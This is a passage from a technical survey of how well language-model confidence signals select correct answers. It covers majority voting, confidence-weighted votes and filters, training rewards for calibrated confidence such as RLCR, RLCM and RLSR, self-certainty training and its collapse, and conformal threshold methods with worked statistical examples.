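The second model helps because its mistakes are partly different. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's figures seem to contradict this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as their general preferences among options would predict.

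The two measurements have different denominators. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had three wrong options. A second model can therefore catch many mistakes by disagreeing, but its agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, as with the panels of judges described earlier.

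### Votes that lower accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often voting makes a correct answer less likely. With 64 samples per question, voting did so on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen.

Voting can lower accuracy on many questions and still raise the average, because it pushes accuracy on each question toward 0% or 100%. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples is almost never right, so accuracy falls by about 30 points. If the right answer comes up 45% of the time and two wrong ones 30% and 25%, the vote is almost always right, and accuracy rises by about 55 points. The count of harmed questions includes tiny losses, such as a fall from 2% to 0%, so it is a poor measure of how much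 harm voting does. A high count is almost unavoidable on a hard test, where the right answer is often not the most common one.

Bahuguna estimates that voting could still add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy if the best number of votes for each question were known. To capture some of this gain, Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if it has at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise draws 64. Accuracy was 36.8%, almost the same as always using 64, because agreement was a poor guide to correctness. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy on questions with little agreement.

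Neither of the models in Bahuguna's test has a reasoning mode, so reasoning can't explain why agreement failed there, contrary to Althoubi's proposal. Shared mistakes are still a plausible cause, because the collision index on GPQA-Diamond is above 0.6 for Qwen3 even with reasoning off.

Agreement is much more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Bahuguna's rule used 37% fewer samples than a fixed budget of 64. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without changing the error rate of the majority answers.

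### Weights that almost never change the result

Weighting votes by confidence might work better than counting them equally. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weight. Six came from single signals: a probe, token entropy, answer log-probability, length, agreement, and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh came from a selector, a linear model that combines all six signals into one estimate of correctness. Testing each weight with eight models on five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote.

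None showed a significant improvement after correcting for the number of tests. Only five had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, while up to 14 would be expected by chance.

The tests had little power, however. The weighted and plain votes differed on 1,010 of 65,576 decisions (1.5%), or 3.6 per test. Even if the weighted vote lost none of the differing decisions in a test, it had to win at least 14 for the result to stay significant after the correction. One of the seven weights was the answer's share of the votes. With that weight, the answer with the most votes still wins, so the 40 of 280 tests that used it could not have found an improvement.

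Where the votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the other cases, the weights gained about 127 correct decisions overall, or 0.2 percentage points. If all 1,010 decisions were independent, chance would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven split. But the seven methods used the same eight candidates for each problem, so the evidence is much weaker. The weights may have a small benefit, but even if the weighted vote had been right every time the votes differed, it would have added only 1.5 points.

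Confidence weights rarely change the result because they vary too little to overturn most leads. If an answer leads by five votes to three, the three minority candidates need an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the majority. Scores between 0.8 and 1 allow a ratio of at most 1.25, which is too small to overturn even a lead of four to three.

A signal can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be useless as a weight. In one case, Althoubi found that length alone separated right from wrong answers on AMC with an AUROC of 0.965. Long answers tend to indicate hard problems, so length does little to help choose among eight answers to the same problem. Hedging words mostly reflect length too. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, correcting for length lowered their AUROC from 0.81 to 0.47.

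Combining the signals didn't help either. Althoubi fitted the selector on MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone.

### When a confident answer token is a bad sign

Surprisingly, the selector's coefficient on the answer's log-probability was negative in three of the four settings, so a more probable answer counted as more likely to be wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. For Qwen3-32B, it was −0.08 with reasoning off and −0.38 with it on.

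Althoubi's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it. The probability of the answer token then measures how firmly the reasoning settled the answer, which can be very firmly even when the reasoning is wrong.

Bahuguna's measurements support the first part of this. For each sample, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even when a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the majority of the model's samples, the median odds in favor of the chosen letter were at least 700 million to one. By the time the model writes its answer, the token probability reflects almost no uncertainty.

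Bahuguna also tested whether the small remaining differences help. Over all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had odds above about 22,000 to one, so the signal gives some information about which questions the model gets right. But a weighted vote needs a signal that separates right from wrong samples for the same question. When Bahuguna made that comparison, the difference was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to +2.1.

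The evidence for a true reversal is weaker. The −0.18 comes from a statistical model that also includes agreement and four other signals, so it describes the effect of log-probability among answers that match on those signals. A signal that rises with correctness when used alone can still have a negative coefficient if agreement already accounts for the information they share. Althoubi gives no confidence intervals for the coefficients, and none of the study's sixteen advance predictions concerned log-probability. The result is a good reason to check the sign of this signal for each model, but not to assume that confident answers from reasoning models are usually wrong.

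### Moving a selector to another model

A team that switches models might want to keep its old selector. Althoubi tested selectors fitted on one model family by applying them to another. A selector fitted on Gemma-3 ranked Olmo-3's answers nearly as well as one fitted on Olmo-3 itself (AUROC 0.837 versus 0.870), but its scores were much less well calibrated (ECE 0.343 versus 0.097).

The length signal shows how this can happen. On MATH-500, Olmo-3 writes six or seven times as many tokens as Gemma-3, and the Gemma selector treats long answers as less likely to be correct. If it subtracts a similar amount from every Olmo answer's estimate, the estimates all drop but their order stays the same. Differences in the other signals, or in how often the two families are right, could have a similar effect.

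This was the worst of the six transfers. By contrast, a selector fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own selector. Transfer can also worsen ranking. The selector fitted on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.728 on Qwen3, compared with 0.843 for the selector fitted on Qwen3. Changing the threshold can make up for lost calibration but not for poor ranking, which requires a new selector.

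### Does the audit contradict the gains from filtering?

The audit's conclusion that confidence weights don't recover what voting loses is compatible with the gains from DeepConf's filters, because Althoubi explicitly leaves filters out of the study. A filter removes a candidate's vote completely, while a weight of 0.8 reduces it by a fifth. DeepConf also chose among 512 candidates. With eight, keeping the top 10% would leave one, which is best-of-N rather than a vote.

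In both the audit and Fu and colleagues' tests of DeepConf, weighting votes by confidence added almost nothing to accuracy by itself. DeepConf gained more when it also discarded low-confidence candidates, but the results for Qwen3-32B, which is also in the audit, make this filtering look less reliable than the averages do. Keeping the top 10% of candidates by tail confidence raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 85.3% to 89.4%, but changed it by between −2.1 and +0.3 points on the other four tests.

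Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments match the audit more closely because they used weighted votes with five or ten samples. With ten samples, weighting votes by P(True) raised accuracy by 1.1% in relative terms. For a model that is right 70% of the time, that is 0.8 percentage points, or about four more correct answers on MATH-500. Althoubi's tests were too small to detect such a gain, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions and nine models.

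They also rescaled the scores before voting, using a setting tuned on separate questions. This spreads out nearly equal scores so the weights can overcome a difference in votes. Without rescaling, the reduction in samples needed for the same accuracy fell from 46% to 32%. A weak result from one set of weights may therefore reflect poor scaling as well as a lack of information.

Two other studies limit how far the audit's result generalizes. Wang and colleagues' voting method, which rewards rising confidence, beat the majority vote by 5.4 points with 512 candidates and no filter. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), the difference between two models was how they had learned to express confidence. Their accuracy on single answers was nearly the same, but confidence weights helped one much more than the other.

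The best test of whether filtering helps when answers share mistakes is *Adapter Thickets* (2026), which compared four pools of 160 votes per question. Some came from models with adapters, small sets of trained weights added to a base model. The filter ranked votes by average log-probability, and cross-validation chose whether to keep all of them, half, a quarter or only the top-ranked one. Filtering raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points in three of the pools. In the fourth, whose errors were the most correlated, it raised accuracy in six settings, lowered it in six and made no difference in four.

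This fits the idea that filters fail when mistakes are shared, but a high collision index doesn't make failure certain. A filter can reverse the vote if the right candidates have higher confidence than those that share a mistake, but not if the two groups are equally confident. Filters can help most when mistakes are shared but held with lower confidence. The collision index measures only how often wrong answers match, so predicting a filter's result also requires comparing the confidence of right and wrong candidates for the same question.

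### An experiment that would decide

Althoubi released the answer and all twelve confidence signals for each of the 74,944 candidates, so a first test would need no new samples. It could check whether voting among only the most confident four of eight candidates beats a plain vote. That would separate the effects of filtering and weighting, though only for small samples.

A full test would give Qwen3 the same problems with reasoning on and off and draw 512 candidates in each mode. It would compare a plain vote, a weighted vote, and filters that keep different shares of the candidates, all on the same sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 candidates. Each filter would need a control that keeps the same number of candidates at random. The researchers would have to choose the share to keep and the scaling of the weights on problems not used in the test.

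The test would need about 4,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain in overall accuracy from a filter that changes 5% of the answers. At the audit's average length, Qwen3-8B would write about 14 billion tokens with reasoning on.

The analysis should split the results by collision index and by the number of correct candidates, since reasoning changes both. If filters beat the random control with and without reasoning, even on problems with a high collision index, the audit's negative result applies only to weights or small samples. If the gain disappears on those problems when reasoning is on, the confidence scores don't identify shared mistakes, and drawing more candidates won't help.

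## Training models so that their confidence can be used for selection

Althoubi's audit tested models as their developers released them, and weighting votes by confidence almost never changed the result. A developer can also train a model so that its confidence tracks correctness. Most such methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

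The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model isn't penalized for overstating its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The model was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37. This equals its error rate, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% nearly every time.

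### The Brier score as a reward

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If a model states a confidence q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. If p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting q = 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting q = 1.

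A model trained on this penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence, because the second term, p(1 − p), is also zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness, and call the method RLCR. When the stated confidence equals p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

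Not every honest scoring rule works here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove their result for honest scoring rules with a suitable bound, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

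RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, because the expected reward for answering, p², is never negative, and even a wild guess earns a little. Abstention depends instead on a threshold applied outside the model.

### What RLCR improves

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. The table shows results on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The last row is for the same model as the first row, but with the average probability of its answer tokens as the score.

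| Score | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Token probability, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |

RLCR makes stated confidence far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. But a drop in overall confidence would explain most of the improvement on HotpotQA. The average Brier penalty there fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always gave 62% as its confidence would get 0.24. Token probability ranks the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR does, so a team with a calibration set could set a threshold on token probability there without any confidence training. RLCR's advantage for selection is on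 the other datasets.

The improvement comes mainly from the reward, although RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and used less than half as many tokens.

Others have had trouble getting the reward to work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward. In the longest, which ran for 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning, so a better setup might have succeeded. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes shows, and a model that nearly always says "90" or "95" rarely states the lower confidence that training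 would need to reward.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a different failure, in which the confidence of Qwen2.5-3B stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. This was probably because the model treated a scale of 0 to 100 as 0 to 10. A Brier reward can reinforce this error, since a confidence of 0.1 has a smaller expected penalty than 1.0 whenever the model is right less than 55% of the time. But confidence also stayed near 0.1 in a run that rewarded only correctness, so the Brier reward can't be the whole explanation.

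### Rewarding a gap in confidence during the reasoning

RLCR judges one number at the end of an answer. RLCM, the method in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, also judges confidence at several points along the way:

1. Cut the model's reasoning at preset lengths.
2. At each cut, force several final answers and record the share that are correct.
3. Have a probe, a small network that reads the model's hidden state, estimate the chance of a correct answer from that point.
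4. Add to the correctness reward a small multiple of the margin, which is the probe's average confidence at cuts where at least half of the forced answers were correct, minus its average at the other cuts.

Suppose the forced answers are mostly wrong at two cuts, where the probe gives 0.3 and 0.4, and mostly right at two later cuts, where it gives 0.6 and 0.8. The margin is the difference between the two averages, 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. With the researchers' weight of 0.1, a correct final answer earns 1.035 instead of 1.

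The paper's description of this as a relative reward that doesn't force confidence to match any particular value is only partly true. If every cut leads to mostly correct answers, there is nothing to subtract, and the margin is the probe's average confidence. The reward then favors high confidence on problems the model can solve throughout and low confidence on those it can't, which should also help with comparisons between questions.

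On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091. Training with a correctness reward gave 62.1% and 0.130, and RLCR gave 61.0% and 0.189. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLCR because its confidence was stated in words, while confidence for the other two was measured with a probe. The original model already had an ECE of 0.101 with a probe, so RLCM's main achievement is raising accuracy by 7.5 points without worsening calibration.

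A fairer test gave every version the same kind of probe. The table shows ECE on three of the harder benchmarks.

| Reward for confidence | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, final answer only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Brier, at every cut | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Margin, at every cut (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Most of the improvement comes from checking confidence during the reasoning, and replacing the Brier score with the margin adds less.

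The scores also work better as voting weights. Weighting votes by confidence raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on correctness by only 0.4 points and lowered the RLCR model's by 0.8 points.

### Rewarding the right order

RLSR, the method from Luo and colleagues whose thresholds appeared in the MedQA test, rewards ranking directly. Its target is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate over all possible answer rates. Each training step pools 1,536 answers and ranks them by stated confidence. A right answer earns a weight that depends on its rank, and a wrong answer loses the same weight. For N answers, the weight of the one ranked r from the bottom is

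1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. A mistake on the most confident answer therefore counts about eight times as much as one on the least confident. The most confident answers get the most weight because they stay in the accepted group as the threshold becomes stricter.

The next table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA. The two confidence columns use only questions that all three versions answered correctly or all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy can't affect them.

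| Training reward | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Accuracy, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLCR has by far the best calibration, but RLSR is much better for selecting answers by confidence. RLSR's advantage is smaller in mathematics, where, after training on a set of problems, 78.8% of the most confident tenth of answers were correct with RLSR, compared with 76.7% with RLCR.

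These results may understate what RLCR can do, because Luo and colleagues trained their own version, which seems to be weaker than the original. On the six other datasets, Damani and colleagues found that RLCR improved both accuracy and ranking over the untrained model, which should lower the area under the risk-coverage curve. In Luo and colleagues' version, trained from the same base model, the area on those datasets rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. With RLSR, it was 0.41.

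### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Confidence can also be trained without rewards. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* starts from the finding that a probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state, just before the answer, is much better calibrated than the confidence the model states. Many users can't run a probe because they only receive text, so the researchers trained the model to state the probe's estimate.

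They sampled 20 answers to each of 15,000 trivia questions and replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score. In one example, the model names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and says it is 85% sure. The probe gives 66%, so both mentions of confidence become 66. The rest of the text stays the same, including the wrong answer (the correct one is Glasgow). A second model then removed examples whose wording no longer fitted the new number. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 of the remaining examples lowered ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions.

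The effect on selection was much smaller. The table shows TriviaQA accuracy with 16 samples per question.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 74.69% |
| Highest confidence | 77.75% |
| Majority vote | 78.59% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 79.05% |
| Perfect selection | 87.19% |

Choosing the most confident answer does worse than counting votes. The weighted vote is 0.5 points ahead of the plain vote, but the confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 1.0. The weighted vote is also more than eight points behind a selector that finds a correct answer whenever there is one.

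A variant of the method suggests why. It labels all of a question's training examples with the average of the probe's 20 scores, which removes any information about which answer is better. Its ECE on the three other datasets is even lower, at 0.099. The model has mainly learned which questions it can answer, which is useful for applying a threshold to single answers but can't help best-of-N.

The training makes the model's claims more consistent. Only one of several conflicting answers can be right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to at most 1. Training lowered the average sum from 2.29 to 1.38, and the share of questions where the sum exceeded 2 fell from a third to 13%.

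Mistakes that the model makes every time still go undetected. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, the model sometimes chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options. The probe's average confidence in those answers was 0.67, so a model that learns from the probe also learns to be fairly confident in them.

### Training on agreement and stopping early

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that, unlike those described so far, doesn't need questions with known answers. Self-Calibration samples several answers to a question, asks the model whether each is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as an initial score. An answer's label is the total score of the samples that gave it, divided by the total score of all samples. If three samples give 42 with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one gives 17 with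 0.6, the label is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8 for 42 and 0.2 for 17. Training then teaches the model to produce this label for a single answer, without the other samples.

The researchers tested three models on six datasets. ECE fell in all 18 combinations, but AUROC also fell in five of them. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, a small DeepSeek model's ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.04, while its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66. A confidence threshold would therefore work less well for that model after training, even though its confidence is better calibrated.

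The trained score can be used to stop sampling early, by resampling only until an answer is accepted. With an average of 16 samples, this rule gave Llama-3.1-8B 83.6% accuracy on MathQA, compared with 81.0% for best-of-16. However, the same rule reached 83.4% with confidence scores from the model before training, so training added 0.2 points. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the median gain from training was 0.3 points.

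It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from stopping at a good answer. In eight of the nine combinations, early stopping has exactly the same reported accuracy as a confidence-weighted vote, which would be unlikely if the rule usually returned single answers. The system may fall back on a vote when no answer passes the threshold, in which case much of the gain comes from voting.

The paper's largest reduction in samples came from the weighted vote, which reached 85.0% accuracy on MathQA with 94.2% fewer samples than a plain vote. This is a best case, because near a plain vote's highest accuracy, many extra samples add very little, so a small improvement in the voting method can replace many samples.

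Using agreement as a training signal is risky for the reasons given in the audit of voting. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, Self-Calibration trains it to be confident in that mistake.

### Confidence as the only reward

All these methods adjust the confidence score to fit some outside estimate of correctness. Training can also use the confidence score itself as the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from a uniform distribution. Its method, Intuitor, samples seven answers to each problem and makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely, without checking whether any of them are correct.

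Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared Intuitor with two other rewards, one for matching the known answer and one for matching the most common sampled answer.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
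| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty gives most of the improvement in mathematics that training with known answers does. It gives more improvement than known answers on the two programming tests, even though the training included no programming. In mathematics, training with the most common answer works as well as training with the known one.

Training a model to give its more confident answers more often raises accuracy without any new information if those answers are right more often. This can work because the model already assigns higher probability to right answers on many problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a range of rewards based on certainty or agreement and concludes that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution over answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025)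 proves that when the reward is based on majority votes, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### How accuracy can rise while the score stops working

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on half of its questions. On the other half, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The table compares this model with one that has learned to always give the first model's most frequent answer to each question.

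| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 45% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a vote over many samples | 50% | 50% |
| pass@N with many samples | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Agreement on the first half | 60% | 100% |
| Agreement on the second half | 50% | 100% |

Training has raised the accuracy of single answers by five percentage points. Before training, a system that answered only when agreement exceeded 55% would have answered half the questions, all correctly. After training, however, agreement is 100% on every question, so no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones, and the ECE of agreement equals the error rate, 0.5. Even a perfect verifier can no longer help on the second half of the questions, because the right answer never appears among the candidates.

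This training can seriously harm a system that uses confidence to select answers, well before accuracy starts to fall. A developer who tracks only accuracy would therefore count the training as a success.

### Long training

Accuracy eventually falls in many experiments. He and colleagues found that it rose and then fell with every reward of this kind they tested. The timing of the fall depended more on how well the original model's confidence matched correctness than on the details of the method. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after such a collapse and found large losses on four mathematics benchmarks with self-certainty, entropy and majority-vote rewards. The model trained with majority-vote rewards had learned to put the same wrong answer in the final-answer box, so its answers agreed perfectly. Its scores on programming tests hardly changed, probably because most of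 its reasoning was intact. Programming scores also fell with the other two rewards.

A small experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) produced an even simpler version of this. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and was rewarded for agreement between its samples. The model mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions. An exploration bonus, which discourages settling on one answer, could prevent this collapse. When the reward was for matching the majority answer and each question had at least 16 samples, preventing a collapse took a smaller bonus than reversing one.

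Training a model on its own output isn't always harmful, and the harm seems to come from using the model's confidence to choose the training texts. If the texts are an unselected sample of the model's output, the expected change is zero, because the model already gives each text the probability at which it is sampled. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested this over five rounds and found that the spread of the model's outputs stayed the same when each round made a single pass over the samples. Choosing the texts by the model's own confidence made its overconfidence worse, although the researchers ran that test only once.

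He and colleagues also found that training on a small set of problems avoided collapse, even when the answers the model initially favored were all wrong. They recommend confidence-based rewards for brief training on the problems at hand, and suggest outside checks for longer training. In their early tests, a reward based on checking answers kept improving the model where confidence-based rewards had failed.

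## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee: conformal language modeling and its successors

Training can make a confidence score more useful, but it doesn't establish how often answers that pass a threshold will be wrong. A threshold that meets its target on a calibration set can still miss it on new questions, as one did on MedQA. Several statistical methods use a calibration set to choose a threshold with a proven limit on the error rate. The limit holds regardless of the score's quality, provided that the calibration questions resemble the later ones and their correctness labels are right.

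### A bound from ranks

These methods grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. For a multiple-choice question, conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single one. Suppose a team has 99 calibration questions and wants the set to contain the right option 90% of the time. The team records the probability that the model gave to the right option on each question, sorts the 99 values, and takes the tenth lowest as the threshold. If that value is 0.08, the system answers a new question with every option whose probability is at least 0.08.

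The model also assigns a probability to the right option for the new question, although the team doesn't know which option that is. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, this probability is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right option only when its probability is among the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time. This argument works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. If they were replaced with random numbers, the set would still contain the right option 90% of the time, but also about 90% of the wrong ones.

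Formally, the questions must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, so any of the other 99 could equally well have been the new one.

### Building a set of answers

Conformal prediction scores every possible answer, which is impossible when the answer is free text. Quach and colleagues solved this by calibrating the sampling procedure. For each question, their system works as follows:

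1. Draw a candidate and compute its quality score, which is its probability under the model, adjusted for length.
2. Reject the candidate if its quality is below the threshold λ₂.
3. Reject it if its similarity to any candidate in the set is above λ₁. The measure of similarity is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set. Stop if the score of the whole set has reached λ₃.
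5. If not, draw again, up to a limit of 20 draws.

The set's score can be the number of candidates in it, the quality of the best one or the total quality of all of them. If each draw had a 30% chance of being correct on every question, seven draws would give a 92% chance of at least one correct answer, and the system could ignore quality. But real questions vary in difficulty, and a good score lets the system stop early on the easy ones.

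The calibration provides this guarantee:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration questions) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the target error rate and δ is the risk of drawing a calibration set whose thresholds miss that target. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets give thresholds that work for at least 90% of new questions.

The guarantee is that the set contains an acceptable answer, but it doesn't identify which one. In one published example, the system summarized a news article about part of a boat that had drifted from Japan to Oregon after the 2011 tsunami. It generated 19 summaries and kept eight, and only the last of those counted as acceptable. That summary had the second-lowest quality score of the eight, so best-of-N with the same score would have returned an unacceptable one.

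### The binomial test by hand

Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds with Learn then Test, a procedure Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021. The procedure starts from the assumption that a given setting of the three thresholds fails more often than the target allows. It accepts the setting only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

Suppose there are 50 calibration questions and the error target is 10%. The team runs the sampling procedure on all 50 and counts the failures, which are the questions whose set contains no acceptable answer. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, the probabilities would be:

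- no failures: 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005
- one failure: 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.029
- two failures: 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ = 0.078

The p-value is the probability of seeing this many failures or fewer if the true failure rate were 10%. It is 0.034 for one failure and 0.112 for two, so at the 5% level the team can approve the setting only if it fails on at most one of the 50 calibration questions, or 2%. With 500 questions it could fail on up to 38, or 7.6%, so a larger calibration set allows less cautious thresholds.

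The same test would not have certified the best threshold from the MedQA experiment, where the target was an error rate of at most 25%. Eight of the 38 answers were wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.36.

### Trying many thresholds

The 5% level applies to a single test, so a team that tries many bad settings will probably find one that passes by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of settings. With ten settings, the p-value must be 0.005 or less, and even a perfect result on 50 questions narrowly fails, because its p-value is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.00515.

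*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (Kaur, McPheat et al., 2025) describes a search over 101 values for each of the three thresholds, or about a million settings. With the Bonferroni correction and a 10% target, a setting would need at least 160 calibration questions, with no failures, to pass.

Quach and colleagues use a more efficient method called Pareto Testing. It uses part of the calibration data to find promising settings and rank them from most to least likely to pass. It then tests them in that order on the rest of the data, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The method can approve a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%, so the level doesn't need to be divided among the tests.

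The system uses the approved setting that best combines small sets with few unnecessary draws. If no setting passes, it returns nothing for any question.

### The first experiments

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | Model | An answer is acceptable if | Questions for the final test of thresholds |
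|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | It matches a radiologist's report on 14 medical labels | about 3,100 |
| News summaries | T5-XL | It has a ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 with a human summary | about 1,500 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matches a reference answer | about 2,900 |

Over 100 random splits of the data, the average failure rate was often close to the target and never above it. On TriviaQA, scoring a set by its highest candidate quality or by the sum of its candidates' qualities produced sets less than half as large as counting candidates. On the two tasks with longer answers, counting candidates produced sets of similar size, but scoring by the highest quality wasted fewer draws. The six published examples from those two tasks contain between two and eight candidates each.

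Two of those six sets contain no acceptable answer. The guarantee allows this because the examples use an error target of 70%. The sampling limit restricts how low the target can go, since the failure rate can't fall below one minus pass@20.

The method can also highlight individual sentences, using another calibrated threshold that limits how often any highlighted sentence is wrong. In one X-ray example, all five reports were unacceptable and the system highlighted nothing.

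### SAFER: calibrating the budget, then the filter

In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) calibrate the number of draws and a filter separately, with an error allowance of α for the draws and β for the filter.

In its first calibration, SAFER draws up to a maximum number of candidates for every calibration question. For each smaller budget N, it counts the questions with no acceptable answer among the first N draws. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true failure rate that the binomial test wouldn't reject. This bound is 9.1% for one failure in 50 questions and 12.1% for two. SAFER uses the smallest N whose bound is at most α. It needs no correction for trying many budgets, because extra draws can't increase the number of failures.

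The second calibration uses only the questions with at least one acceptable answer among those N draws. An answer's uncertainty is its negative log-probability, and the filter removes answers above a threshold. SAFER picks the strictest threshold that satisfies

(failures + 1) / (questions + 1) ≤ β,

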